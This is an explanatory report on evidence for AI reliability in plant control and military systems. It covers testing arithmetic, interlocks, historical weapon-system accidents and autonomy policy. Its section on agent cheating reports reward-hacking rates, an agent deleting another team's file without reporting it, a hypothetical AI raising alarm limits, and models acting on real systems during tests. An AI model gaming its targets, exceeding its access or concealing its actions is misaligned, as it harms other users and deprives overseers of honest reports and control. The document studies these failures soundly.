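An AI connected to an industrial control system can open a valve or trip a breaker itself, while an AI that directs a technician depends on that person to do the work. The owner of a connected AI therefore needs stronger evidence that it won't make a dangerous mistake. How strong the evidence must be depends mainly on how much authority the AI has over the equipment.

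### Three levels of authority

| What the AI does | What happens before the equipment moves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | A person reads the advice and decides | Document search at a Californian nuclear plant |
| Sets targets within limits | A conventional controller checks the target and works towards it | Cooling in Google's data centres |
| Acts directly | Nothing, unless a separate safety device intervenes | A distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant |

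By 2025, staff at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant were using a generative AI program to search millions of pages of technical documents. The program isn't connected to the reactor's controls, so a wrong answer does harm only if someone acts on it. But people do act on wrong advice, as the doctors in the Pakistani trial did.

Google has let AI set cooling targets in some of its data centres since 2018. Every five minutes the AI takes readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how different settings would affect energy use. It chooses the best combination within its safety limits, and the local control system checks that choice against its own limits before using it. Operators can switch the AI off at any time.

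The chemical company ENEOS Materials lets AI operate valves on a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. Staff had run the column by hand because conventional controllers could not manage it. The AI, made by Yokogawa, ran the column for 35 days in a trial in early 2022, and ENEOS Materials adopted it permanently the next year. In November 2025 Yokogawa announced that several AI agents using the same method were controlling part of Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia.

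The AI systems at Google and ENEOS Materials are specialised programs trained for one process, not language models. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries, describes the same division. Predictive models typically run close to the equipment, while language models run in the business network, sometimes using data copied from the plant.

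### Safety integrity levels

Engineers set a reliability target for each safety function, such as closing a fuel valve when the pressure gets too high. The standard IEC 61508 defines four levels of these targets, called safety integrity levels. Each level limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour for functions that work continuously, and the chance of failing when needed for functions that act only occasionally.

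| Level | Continuous function: less than one dangerous failure in | Failure-free running needed to show this | Occasional function: less than one failure in | Failure-free tests needed to show this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 hours | 34 years | 10 demands | 30 |
| 2 | 1 million hours | 340 years | 100 demands | 300 |
| 3 | 10 million hours | 3,400 years | 1,000 demands | 3,000 |
| 4 | 100 million hours | 34,000 years | 10,000 demands | 30,000 |

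The testing times come from a short calculation. If a system fails at a constant rate λ per hour, its chance of running for *n* hours without a failure is e^(−λ*n*). The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

- e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

To show that a system fails less than once in 10 million hours, engineers need to test it for 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years, without a failure. A single failure would lengthen the test.

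For software, the standard therefore relies mostly on prescribed development methods, such as reviews and structured testing, which get stricter at each higher level. These methods suit code that people write and can read line by line, but they fit a neural network poorly because its behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers that a training program has adjusted. The 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at levels 2, 3 and 4.

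### Butler and Finelli's argument

The targets for aircraft are stricter still. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight-control program that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 100 copies at once would reduce the wait for the first failure to 11,415 years, and testing 10,000 would reduce it to 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought owners of such expensive systems could rarely afford to test more than ten copies.

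They also examined two shortcuts. The first is to record how a program's failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, and extrapolate. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first correction and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 corrections. But the remaining bugs cause failures less and less often, so finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

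The other shortcut is to use N-version programming and multiply the versions' failure rates. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, they fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Shared mistakes might raise the true rate to once in 10 million hours, but a century of testing would probably not reveal even one joint failure. Engineers who assumed independence would then underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of 1,000.

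Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either accept weaker reliability targets or stop claiming to have demonstrated the stricter ones by experiment. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* similarly finds that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. The argument applies to AI at least as strongly as to ordinary software. It doesn't show that a program is unsafe, and airliners have flown with computer controls for decades.

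### What other evidence can show

Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence research laboratory, replies in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one useful case, though probably not in all. Because standards are unlikely to require such measurements, a company that only follows the standards may miss a chance to reduce risk.

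Software that makes decisions less often can be tested in less time. By Butler and Finelli's formula, a program that makes one decision a day would need about 1.3 years of testing to reach its first expected failure, if a computer could test each decision in a tenth of a second. They warn that less frequent decisions usually take longer to compute and that somebody has to check each answer. Still, the shorter testing time is a practical reason to let AI set targets instead of controlling valves directly. A controller that sets a target every five minutes makes 360 million decisions in 30 million hours. At a tenth of a second each, 1,000 computers could simulate them all in ten hours.

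Making the simulation realistic is the harder problem, because a simulation includes only the faults that people have thought of. Simulating Leveson's chemical reactor for 30 million hours would not have exposed the danger if the low-oil signal never arrived just after the catalyst was added.

Running many units in parallel provides evidence from real conditions. Ten thousand plants with identical controllers accumulate 30 million operating hours in 125 days. Those hours support the level 3 rate only if all the controllers run the same software and face conditions like those of future plants. The count should restart after an update that changes the AI's behaviour.

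Mathematical proof can also help. Most large neural networks are too complicated for a useful proof about a whole plant, but engineers can prove things about a small program that checks the AI's commands. Suppose they find in tests that the AI gives a dangerous command in one situation out of 1,000, and the proof makes them 99% sure that the checker has no faults. The chance that a dangerous command gets through is then at most about one in 100,000 situations, even if a faulty checker would miss every one. The 99% is a judgement, but it is a much more modest claim than one failure in 10 million hours.

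### Why average accuracy is not reliability

An AI agent that is right 99.9% of the time seems reliable, but many tasks have a lot of steps. If each step succeeds independently and the agent cannot correct a mistake, the chance of completing 1,000 steps is:

- At 99% per step: 0.004%
- At 99.9% per step: 37%
- At 99.99% per step: 90%
- At 99.999% per step: 99%

People would do badly by this calculation too. The HEART method gives a technician following a written procedure a basic error rate of 0.003 per step, so the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is 5%. Technicians finish long jobs because they notice and correct many of their mistakes. An agent that corrected nine out of ten of its mistakes would raise its chance of success from 37% to 90%.

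AI agents often struggle to stay accurate over long tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long tasks to 44% in the last third. Agents tended to make their first mistake about a third of the way through and seldom recovered. Errors were therefore not independent, and accuracy measured on short tasks would have overestimated success on long ones. The study also concludes that every model must fall below any reliability target if the task is long enough. That holds only if errors stay uncorrected, so checking the plant's state after each step and correcting any errors can improve reliability.

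### How consistent agents are

Accuracy also hides which tasks an agent gets wrong. Suppose two agents both succeed 80% of the time. One always solves the same 80 tasks out of 100, and the other has an 80% chance at every task. Operators can keep the first agent away from the 20 tasks it cannot do, but the second may fail at anything. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference by repeating each task and averaging the following score:

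- Consistency on a task = (2 × success rate − 1)²

The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.36.

The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents tried 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, five times each. The researchers left out 24 other airline tasks in which an earlier study had found errors. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail 20% of the time.

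Reliability improved only slightly over those two years, although accuracy rose much more. Agents usually coped with failed tools, but rewording an instruction could make some of them fail. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order. The order may not matter when an agent is researching a question, but in a chemical plant it matters a great deal whether the cooling water or the catalyst goes in first.

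Recent models were better at estimating how often they were right overall, but not consistently better at telling which of their answers were wrong. This weakens a common safeguard, in which the AI handles routine decisions and passes uncertain ones to a person, because the AI does not pass on wrong decisions it is confident about.

Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the other 1%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise finds that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. It recommends also measuring how well a system recovers and how well people can control it.

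Neither set of tasks involved industrial equipment, and newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 may be more consistent. A plant owner could run the same kind of test in a simulation. Repeating a task five times to see whether the AI does the same thing each time takes little effort.

### How often agents cheat

An AI can also meet its target in a way that defeats the purpose. For example, an AI told to reduce the number of alarms could raise the limits at which they sound. Researchers call this reward hacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched on 1 December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of these scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team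 was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide enough that the order near the top of the table is uncertain, but the difference between the top and bottom is clear. The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

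The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In its hacking tests, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. These figures are not comparable with Gray Swan's, because the models and tasks differ, and neither set predicts how often an AI would cheat in a factory. But they are a reason for a plant owner to choose a model partly on its record of cheating, and to measure results with instruments that the AI cannot alter.

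Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude models had acted on real systems during tests because a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. Engineers testing an AI on a simulated plant should therefore make sure that the test setup has no connection to the real plant.

### AI, conventional controllers and human operators

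Most industrial controllers use a formula that engineers have relied on for about a century. The controller compares a reading with its target and calculates a correction from the error *e*:

- Correction = *A* × *e* + *B* × (sum of past errors) + *C* × (rate of change of *e*)

Engineers choose the constants *A*, *B* and *C*, and can calculate in advance how the controller will respond to a sudden change. The same readings always produce the same correction. The formula works well for controlling a single temperature or flow, but less well when many variables affect one another or when a change takes hours to show its effect.

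AI can run some industrial systems more efficiently than human operators or existing controllers. Yokogawa reported that its AI used about 40% less steam on the ENEOS Materials column than people operating it by hand. In a 2022 experiment on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings, DeepMind's AI used 9% and 13% less energy than the existing controllers. The saving on the column was larger partly because the column was hard to run by hand. These results are evidence of efficiency, but they provide little evidence about rare, dangerous failures.

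Unlike human operators, AI can monitor thousands of readings without a lapse in attention. It can also respond in the seconds available before Spain's 2025 blackout. People are better at using information that no sensor provides, such as an odd smell or a phone call from a neighbouring plant. They can also ask whether the target still makes sense. An AI's predictions may get worse as pumps wear or the plant changes its raw materials, because its training data describes the plant as it used to be. CISA calls this model drift.

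The best large comparison of AI and people controlling a dangerous machine comes from driving. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. By the company's own analysis, they had about 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. This is strong evidence that AI can outperform people at a difficult control task, but it does not come close to showing the reliability that a chemical plant may require. At an average of 20 miles an hour, the cars had driven for about 6 million hours. Even if a kind of failure never occurred in that time, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 2 million hours.

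Copies of the same AI controller also share its faults, so an unusual condition may cause the same mistake in every plant where it arises, whereas human operators in different plants make different mistakes at different times. Adding a different model as a checker helps less than it seems, because different models often make the same mistakes.

### Interlocks, limits and manual fallback

An interlock is a separate device that prevents a dangerous action whatever the controller commands. For example, a pressure switch can cut off a boiler's fuel. The Therac-20's independent circuits did the same job when its software failed. An interlock also makes the testing problem much smaller:

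- The AI gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours
- The interlock fails once in 1,000 demands
- If the two are independent, an accident happens once in a million hours, or 114 years

Demonstrating the last figure directly would take 3 million hours without an accident. It is feasible for a company to demonstrate the first two, which takes about 3,000 hours of operation and 3,000 tests of the interlock.

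The safety interlock must be independent of the AI. Suppose the AI issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and 5% of those commands result from a faulty pressure sensor. If the interlock uses the same sensor, it will fail to block them, and the plant will have an accident about once in 20,000 hours, or a little over two years. The interlock therefore needs its own sensor, power supply and logic, and the AI should have no way to change the interlock's settings. In 2017 attackers reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant through its network, and an AI agent with access to the same network might reach them too.

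Interlocks work best where the equipment has a safe state, such as a boiler with its fuel off. A power grid has no such state. In Spain, protection systems disconnected some generators, which raised the voltage for the others. An interlock also cannot detect slow damage that occurs within its limits, such as the gradual corrosion of a pipe at a permitted temperature.

Limited authority restricts the commands themselves. An owner might let the AI set a reactor's target temperature anywhere between 170 and 180°C. If the AI asks for 190, the controller stays at 180. The owner can also limit how fast the target changes, which gives people time to intervene:

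- Fastest safe change = safety margin ÷ time an operator needs to notice and respond

With a margin of 15 degrees and a response time of 10 minutes, the temperature should rise no faster than 1.5 degrees a minute. The designers also have to limit combinations of settings, because a catalyst flow and a water flow that are each acceptable may be dangerous together.

Rate limits also keep AI systems from reacting too quickly to one another. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, by Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, applies Perrow's theory to AI and argues that algorithms that interact directly will form complex, tightly coupled systems, in which a serious accident is only a matter of time. Like Perrow's, the argument doesn't estimate how often accidents will happen, but it identifies the right thing to limit, which is direct interaction between algorithms. If two AI systems share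 a steam supply and each can change its demand by only 1% a minute, their operators may notice a harmful interaction before it spreads.

Manual control is the last resort when an AI fails, and usually a conventional controller is needed first to hold the process steady. While the AI is running, this controller should track its settings so that the handover does not jolt the equipment. Once the conventional controller has taken over, operators can decide whether to carry on at lower output or shut down. They need regular practice on the plant as it is now, because it may have changed so much over several years of AI use that the old procedures no longer work.

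### What governments advise and require

The joint guidance of 3 December 2025 recommends most of these precautions. CISA and its partners advise owners to check first whether an established technology would meet the need, and to test AI away from live equipment. They prefer that the plant send data out to the AI without giving it permanent access. They also advise owners to keep a separate record of what the AI does and to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should ask suppliers which products contain AI and insist on being able to switch the AI off.

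The document states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can produce plausible but false information. This guidance is sound for interlocks, which have to be simple and predictable. As models improve, it may prove too cautious for advice to operators, who could use a language model to find the right procedure in an emergency and then check it.

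The guidance relies heavily on keeping a person involved in important decisions. It warns that an AI acting directly on equipment can cause problems that escalate before operators notice them, and that operators who depend on AI may lose their manual skills. Both problems limit what human approval can achieve. A person can approve a new temperature target once an hour, but not a valve movement every second. Fast control has to rely on interlocks and limits for protection, and people are more useful for setting those limits and reviewing the records.

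The guidance is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding. It classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. Suppliers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. A separate EU regulation on machinery applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body, not the manufacturer, to assess safety components that use machine learning to change their own behaviour.

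## How automated military systems fail and what AI changes

A chemical plant can usually shut down if its AI controller behaves strangely, but a warship under attack has no such safe state. In May 1987 the frigate USS *Stark* did not fire on an Iraqi jet approaching it in the Persian Gulf, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. Fourteen months later the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an approaching aircraft in the same region, killing 290 civilians. Military engineers have to limit both errors, but reducing one often increases the other. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive on weapons that can choose targets, therefore asks designers to reduce mistaken attacks to an acceptable level without making weapons that never fire.

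### An enemy, little evidence and little time

An enemy looks for weak points in a military system, unlike a storm that hits a power grid. A latent fault that would cause trouble by chance in one engagement out of 10,000 can cause it in every engagement once the enemy learns how to trigger it. The enemy can also attack the equipment that a weapon depends on. In Stanley (2026), *Written Statement for the Record*, the Pentagon's chief AI officer told Congress that Iranian drones and missiles had targeted commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

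Armed forces also have few real uses of their systems to learn from. Britain's flight-planning software processed more than 15 million plans in five years, whereas the Patriot air defence system was used in 12 engagements in the 2003 Iraq war. Between wars, weapons go years without being used against a real target while salt, dust and vibration wear them out. Corrosion alone costs the US military billions of dollars a year. Secrecy keeps many of the lessons from outside engineers.

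Weapons that take decades to develop are used in minutes or seconds. The electronics company RCA won the main contract for Aegis, the *Vincennes*'s combat system, in 1969. In 1988 the ship's crew had about four minutes to decide whether to fire.

In Ding (2024), *Machine Failing*, a study in the *Texas National Security Review*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that many accidents begin during this long development. The US military has usually bought software by the "waterfall" method. Officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the software, and the people who will use it first try it near the end, when changing the basic design costs too much. Ding expects three kinds of trouble from this:

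- Operators get confusing displays and controls.
- Developers do not find out how operators will really use the system, as with the Patriot's clock at Dhahran.
- Known problems stay uncorrected because it is too late to redesign anything.

Ding thinks Perrow's theory and high-reliability theory both overlook these earlier decisions because they mostly examine systems already in service. He tests his own theory on three accidents and one success.

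### USS Vincennes, 1988: climbing or descending?

On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports that speedboats were attacking merchant ships. Iran Air Flight 655 approached on its way across the Gulf. Aegis data correctly showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would, but the crew took it for an F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them. They fired two missiles and killed everyone on the airliner.

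The display showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare altitude readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on ships with forerunners of Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s. He recalled that the Navy discussed RCA's software specification in a single meeting of a few hours.

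Aegis gives each aircraft a track number, and a change to the airliner's number may have added to the confusion. By one reconstruction, Aegis changed it from 4474 to 4131 to match the number entered by a nearby ship, then gave 4474 to a US Navy plane landing on an aircraft carrier. Anyone who then asked for 4474 would have seen data for a plane that really was descending. Aegis did not alert operators to such changes.

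The official investigators mainly blamed human error under stress. Their 153-page report refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA, which supports Ding's complaint that investigators ignore developers. But the captain of the USS *Sides*, a nearby frigate, tracked the same aircraft and judged it not to be a threat. The comparison is imperfect because his ship was not fighting speedboats, but it suggests that the display made the error more likely without making it unavoidable.

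### Patriot, 2003: three incidents with friendly aircraft

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The operators had about a minute to decide. They were inexperienced and had learned to rely on the computer's classification. British investigators concluded that the Tornado's own identification equipment had probably failed too.

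Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot responded by firing a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Several Patriot radars close together had followed the same aircraft, and their overlapping signals had produced a "ghost track", the path of a ballistic missile that did not exist.

Raytheon, the main contractor, had been modernising the Patriot's software since 1985, but took operators' feedback only when development was nearly complete. Testers had found that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or covered it in training. In exercises, Patriots had also struggled to tell friend from foe. A Pentagon advisory board later wrote that it "remains puzzled" why this was never properly fixed.

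The Tornado shootdown is Ding's strongest case. The fault was known, so it was not the kind of surprise Perrow describes, and even a better crew would have had only a minute and little information to overrule the computer. The ghost track fits Perrow's theory more closely, because it depended on an interaction between radars that developers would have struggled to foresee.

### USS John S. McCain, 2017: who is steering?

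The destroyer *John S. McCain* had a touch-screen navigation system that let sailors steer from several stations. Its commander did not understand some of the automatic functions, so he usually ran the system in a backup mode that removed safeguards. On 21 August 2017, near Singapore, the crew moved some controls from one station to another, lost track of which station was steering and thought the steering had failed. They also slowed only one propeller when they thought they had slowed both. This turned the ship into the path of an oil tanker, and the collision killed ten sailors.

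Crews had regularly disabled the touch screens to avoid turning the rudder by accident, and had ignored fault messages that were hard to read. The Navy ordered the system from Northrop Grumman in 2008 without consulting its own specialists in how people use equipment. It surveyed its crews only after the collision, and found that they "overwhelmingly" preferred mechanical controls.

The bridge crew's exhaustion and limited training on the system were also important causes. US accident investigators concluded that the touch-screen design made the crew's errors more likely.

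### Kabul, 2021: repairs in twelve hours

In August 2021 the United States and its allies flew more than 120,000 people out of Kabul in 17 days. The US Air Force scheduled the flights with software from Kessel Run, its own programming unit, which releases software in small steps and collects users' comments throughout. The software could not handle so many flights and at times failed to load. Users told the programmers what they needed, and the programmers tried out changes on a separate copy and made several corrections within 12 hours. The military planned and directed 2,627 flights during the operation.

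The users could also tell when the tool had failed to load, whereas nothing on the *Vincennes*'s displays would have shown the crew that they had misread a plausible number. A bad schedule might have left a plane without fuel from a tanker aircraft, which is a serious problem, but people could often correct it before take-off.

### Did development set the users up to fail?

Ding's evidence shows that developers made dangerous errors more likely in all three accidents, but not how much the waterfall method contributed. The military bought most of its software that way, including software that worked well, so it is not surprising that the method was used in all three cases. Perrow makes the same objection to investigators who look only at the sites of accidents. Other Aegis cruisers had similar displays and did not shoot down an airliner. Kabul is a single success, and nobody knows how a traditional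 contractor's software would have performed there.

A better test would compare accident rates for similar systems developed in different ways, but secrecy and small numbers make that difficult. Involving operators early is cheap compared with redesigning a finished system. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) shows that the problem persists. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Calls on DOW to Modernize Weapon System Testing Policies* reports that the Pentagon's testing policies leave out four practices of leading technology companies, including involving testers early and getting continuing feedback from users.

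Frequent updates bring risks of their own, and Ding himself doubts that continuous releases suit systems such as nuclear command and control.

### Three false nuclear warnings

Computers that warn of nuclear attack have produced convincing false alarms on both sides:

| Date | What the screens showed | Cause | Why people doubted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A large Soviet attack on the United States | Data from a training exercise entered the live warning system | Satellites and radars had detected no missiles |
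| 3 June 1980 | Changing numbers of Soviet missiles, such as 2 and then 220 | A faulty chip put 2s where there should have been 0s | The numbers made no sense, and the sensors showed nothing |
| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles heading for the Soviet Union | Satellites mistook sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust | The officer on duty expected a real attack to be much larger |

In 1979 fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president on board. Officers needed about six minutes to establish that there was no attack. In 1980 the warning centre constantly sent test messages to other command posts to show that the connection worked. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, so one bad chip could make a test look like an attack. When this happened, bomber crews started their engines.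 The same fault caused another false alarm three days later. The Air Force then added error checks to the messages and built a separate site for tests and exercises.

The officer in 1983 was Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel at a bunker near Moscow. He had less information than the Americans, because ground radars could not confirm the attack until the missiles came over the horizon. He distrusted the new satellite system and reported the alert as a false alarm, though he later said he had not been sure.

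### What near misses can prove

These cases show that people can recognise a false alarm when they have a few minutes and either a second source of information or a good idea of what a real attack would look like. They do not show how reliably people do so. If people judge correctly three times out of three, the usual 95% calculation still allows an error rate as high as 63%:

- (1 − error rate)³ = 0.05, so error rate = 63%

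A longer record comes from a 1980 US Senate report, which counted about 150 false signs of attack in 18 months that were serious enough for officers to evaluate. None led to a launch, which lowers the upper limit on the rate of wrong judgements to about 2%. But at 100 such alarms a year, even a 2% rate would mean two wrong judgements a year. Most of the alarms were also much easier to dismiss than the three in the table.

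The record of nuclear alarms is also subject to selection bias. Nearly all the cases in it are ones that people judged correctly, because few people would be left to study a mistake that started a nuclear war. Even if Petrov had reported an attack, war would not necessarily have followed, because his superiors would still have had to believe him and order a launch.

The cases also cannot show that a machine would have done worse. If its designers had thought to require satellites and radars to agree, a program would have rejected all three alarms, as long as the sensors did not share a fault. People also contributed to the 1979 alarm by running an exercise on equipment connected to the live system. Petrov's reasoning is harder to automate because he used his knowledge of how a nuclear war might begin, and nobody had any examples to train a computer on.

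### Military AI in late 2026

AI played a large part in Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. The main tool was the Maven Smart System, which combines drone video, intelligence and other data and helps staff find and choose targets. By mid-May, according to Stanley, Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets. He said that targeting which used to take days now took seconds, but also, in the same statement, that the time needed to coordinate targeting had fallen from weeks to hours. These claims may describe different steps. Neither measures accuracy, and Stanley gave no figure for wrongly identified targets.

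Most other uses are more routine. By May the Pentagon's general AI service, GenAI.mil, had 1.2 million users and more than 60,000 AI agents, which did tasks such as searching the laws that govern the department. The Pentagon is also buying cheap drones in large numbers. A remotely piloted drone may be useless if jamming cuts its radio link, so armed forces have a strong reason to let drones finish an attack without an operator.

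On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for drones and robots. He wanted operators, engineers and companies to adapt equipment together in quick cycles (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). This is close to Ding's remedy, although Hegseth's aim is speed more than safety. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command working by 1 October.

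### US rules on autonomous weapons

The 2023 directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", which it does not define. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot, but three senior officials must approve most new ones before development and again before use. The deputy defense secretary can waive this approval in an urgent case.

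The directive does not require the senior review for weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against fast attacks, if an operator supervises them and their targets are objects such as missiles or aircraft. Patriot and Aegis provide this kind of defense, and both have killed people their operators did not mean to attack. The directive also does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover software that only recommends targets, however strongly that software influences a strike. A House bill would require guidelines for AI used in planning and target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

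On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*). The same order stops companies from disabling AI models that the military has already deployed (Constantin, 2026, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*). The ban removes one way to stop a faulty model, although a commander can reasonably object to a supplier switching off a system during a battle. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego warned Hegseth in a letter that a hurried revision could endanger American and allied troops, and asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing (Gallego, 2026).

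The order followed a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to remove contract terms barring the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. In Liang (2026), *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Arms Control Association calls the Pentagon's response coercive and unprecedented. It also describes a draft law that a Senate committee approved on 10 June. The draft would require ways for operators to intervene, records of how systems chose their targets, and a database of failures and near misses. It would also forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The database could be especially useful, because armed forces have few real engagements to learn from. Both houses of Congress still had to approve the draft, and the House version was less specific.

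### Testing and upkeep

The office that oversees realistic testing of US weapons has been shrinking while its work grows. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut staff and drop any functions that the law did not require. Those cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight", according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) from GAO, the congressional audit office. Liang adds that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. A Royal Australian Air Force note on the Iran campaign cites experts who doubt that the Pentagon has enough staff and facilities to check AI systems independently.

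Advanced weapons also need a lot of repair. GAO reported in 2023 that the F-35 fighter could perform at least one of its missions only about 55% of the time, well below the Pentagon's goal. Repair workshops were behind schedule, spare parts were short, and the military depended on contractors for technical data. Better AI on board would not help an aircraft waiting for a part. The repair burden could grow as units receive thousands of drones whose software, sensors and batteries all need attention, although units can throw away cheap drones that break.

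### Would AI make fewer mistakes?

The best argument for military AI is that people perform badly when they are tired or overloaded. Before Maven, intelligence analysts often spent 16-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies. Software can direct an analyst to the few minutes that matter. Software might also have helped in the older accidents. A program far simpler than modern AI could have alerted the *Vincennes*'s crew that the airliner was climbing. Even *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from ARI, an advocacy group concerned about autonomous weapons, accepts that there is a serious case for military autonomy, because faster decisions can affect who wins.

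People also make fatal errors without automation. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former US Army Ranger writes about a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, and still argues for keeping human judgement in the use of weapons.

The main argument against relying on AI is that it tends to be least reliable in conditions unlike its training data, and an enemy will try to create those conditions with decoys, camouflage and false signals. Accuracy on last year's videos may be a poor guide to accuracy against an opponent who has changed tactics. A decoy can fool a human analyst too, but one that fools an AI model could fool every copy of it.

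Speed also increases the number of errors when the error rate stays the same. If 1% of identifications are wrong, a force that strikes 1,000 targets hits 10 wrong ones, and a force that strikes 13,000 hits 130. To keep the number of wrong strikes from rising, AI would need an error rate one-thirteenth that of the slower method. Even if wrong strikes did rise, the total harm could be smaller if the extra strikes ended a war sooner.

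### What does a human approver add?

Officials often answer these concerns by promising that a person will approve each attack. In March 2026 Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, wrote in Military Times that a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions is "not a safeguard but a design failure". Like Bainbridge, he argued that the person's attention and skills fade, and his main example was the Therac-25. He concluded that the illusion of oversight is worse than no oversight, because it makes people confident in a system that nobody controls. In September witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

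Experiments on overtrust suggest that Dickerson is right about people who only press a button, but the strongest reply is that military staff can do much more. In Task & Purpose, the retired Air Force general David Deptula distinguishes between AI that supports the sequence of steps leading to a strike and AI that controls it. When AI only supports the sequence, people can set the objective, compare a proposed target with other intelligence and reject it. Officers could dismiss the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 because they had access to the sensors and did not have to rely on the warning screen. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Pentagon's advisory board also wanted operators to have more control.

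The claim that a weak check is worse than none is true only under certain conditions. For a given number of strikes:

- Wrong strikes = wrong targets proposed by the AI × (1 − share the approver catches)

An approver who catches 30% of the wrong targets an AI proposes prevents 30% of the wrong strikes. But commanders who trust this check may use the AI in harder conditions. If the AI then proposes twice as many wrong targets, the approver still misses 70% of them, and there are 40% more wrong strikes than if the AI had been used alone in the easier conditions. At a 30% catch rate, adding the approver increases wrong strikes only if the number of wrong targets proposed rises by more than about 43%.

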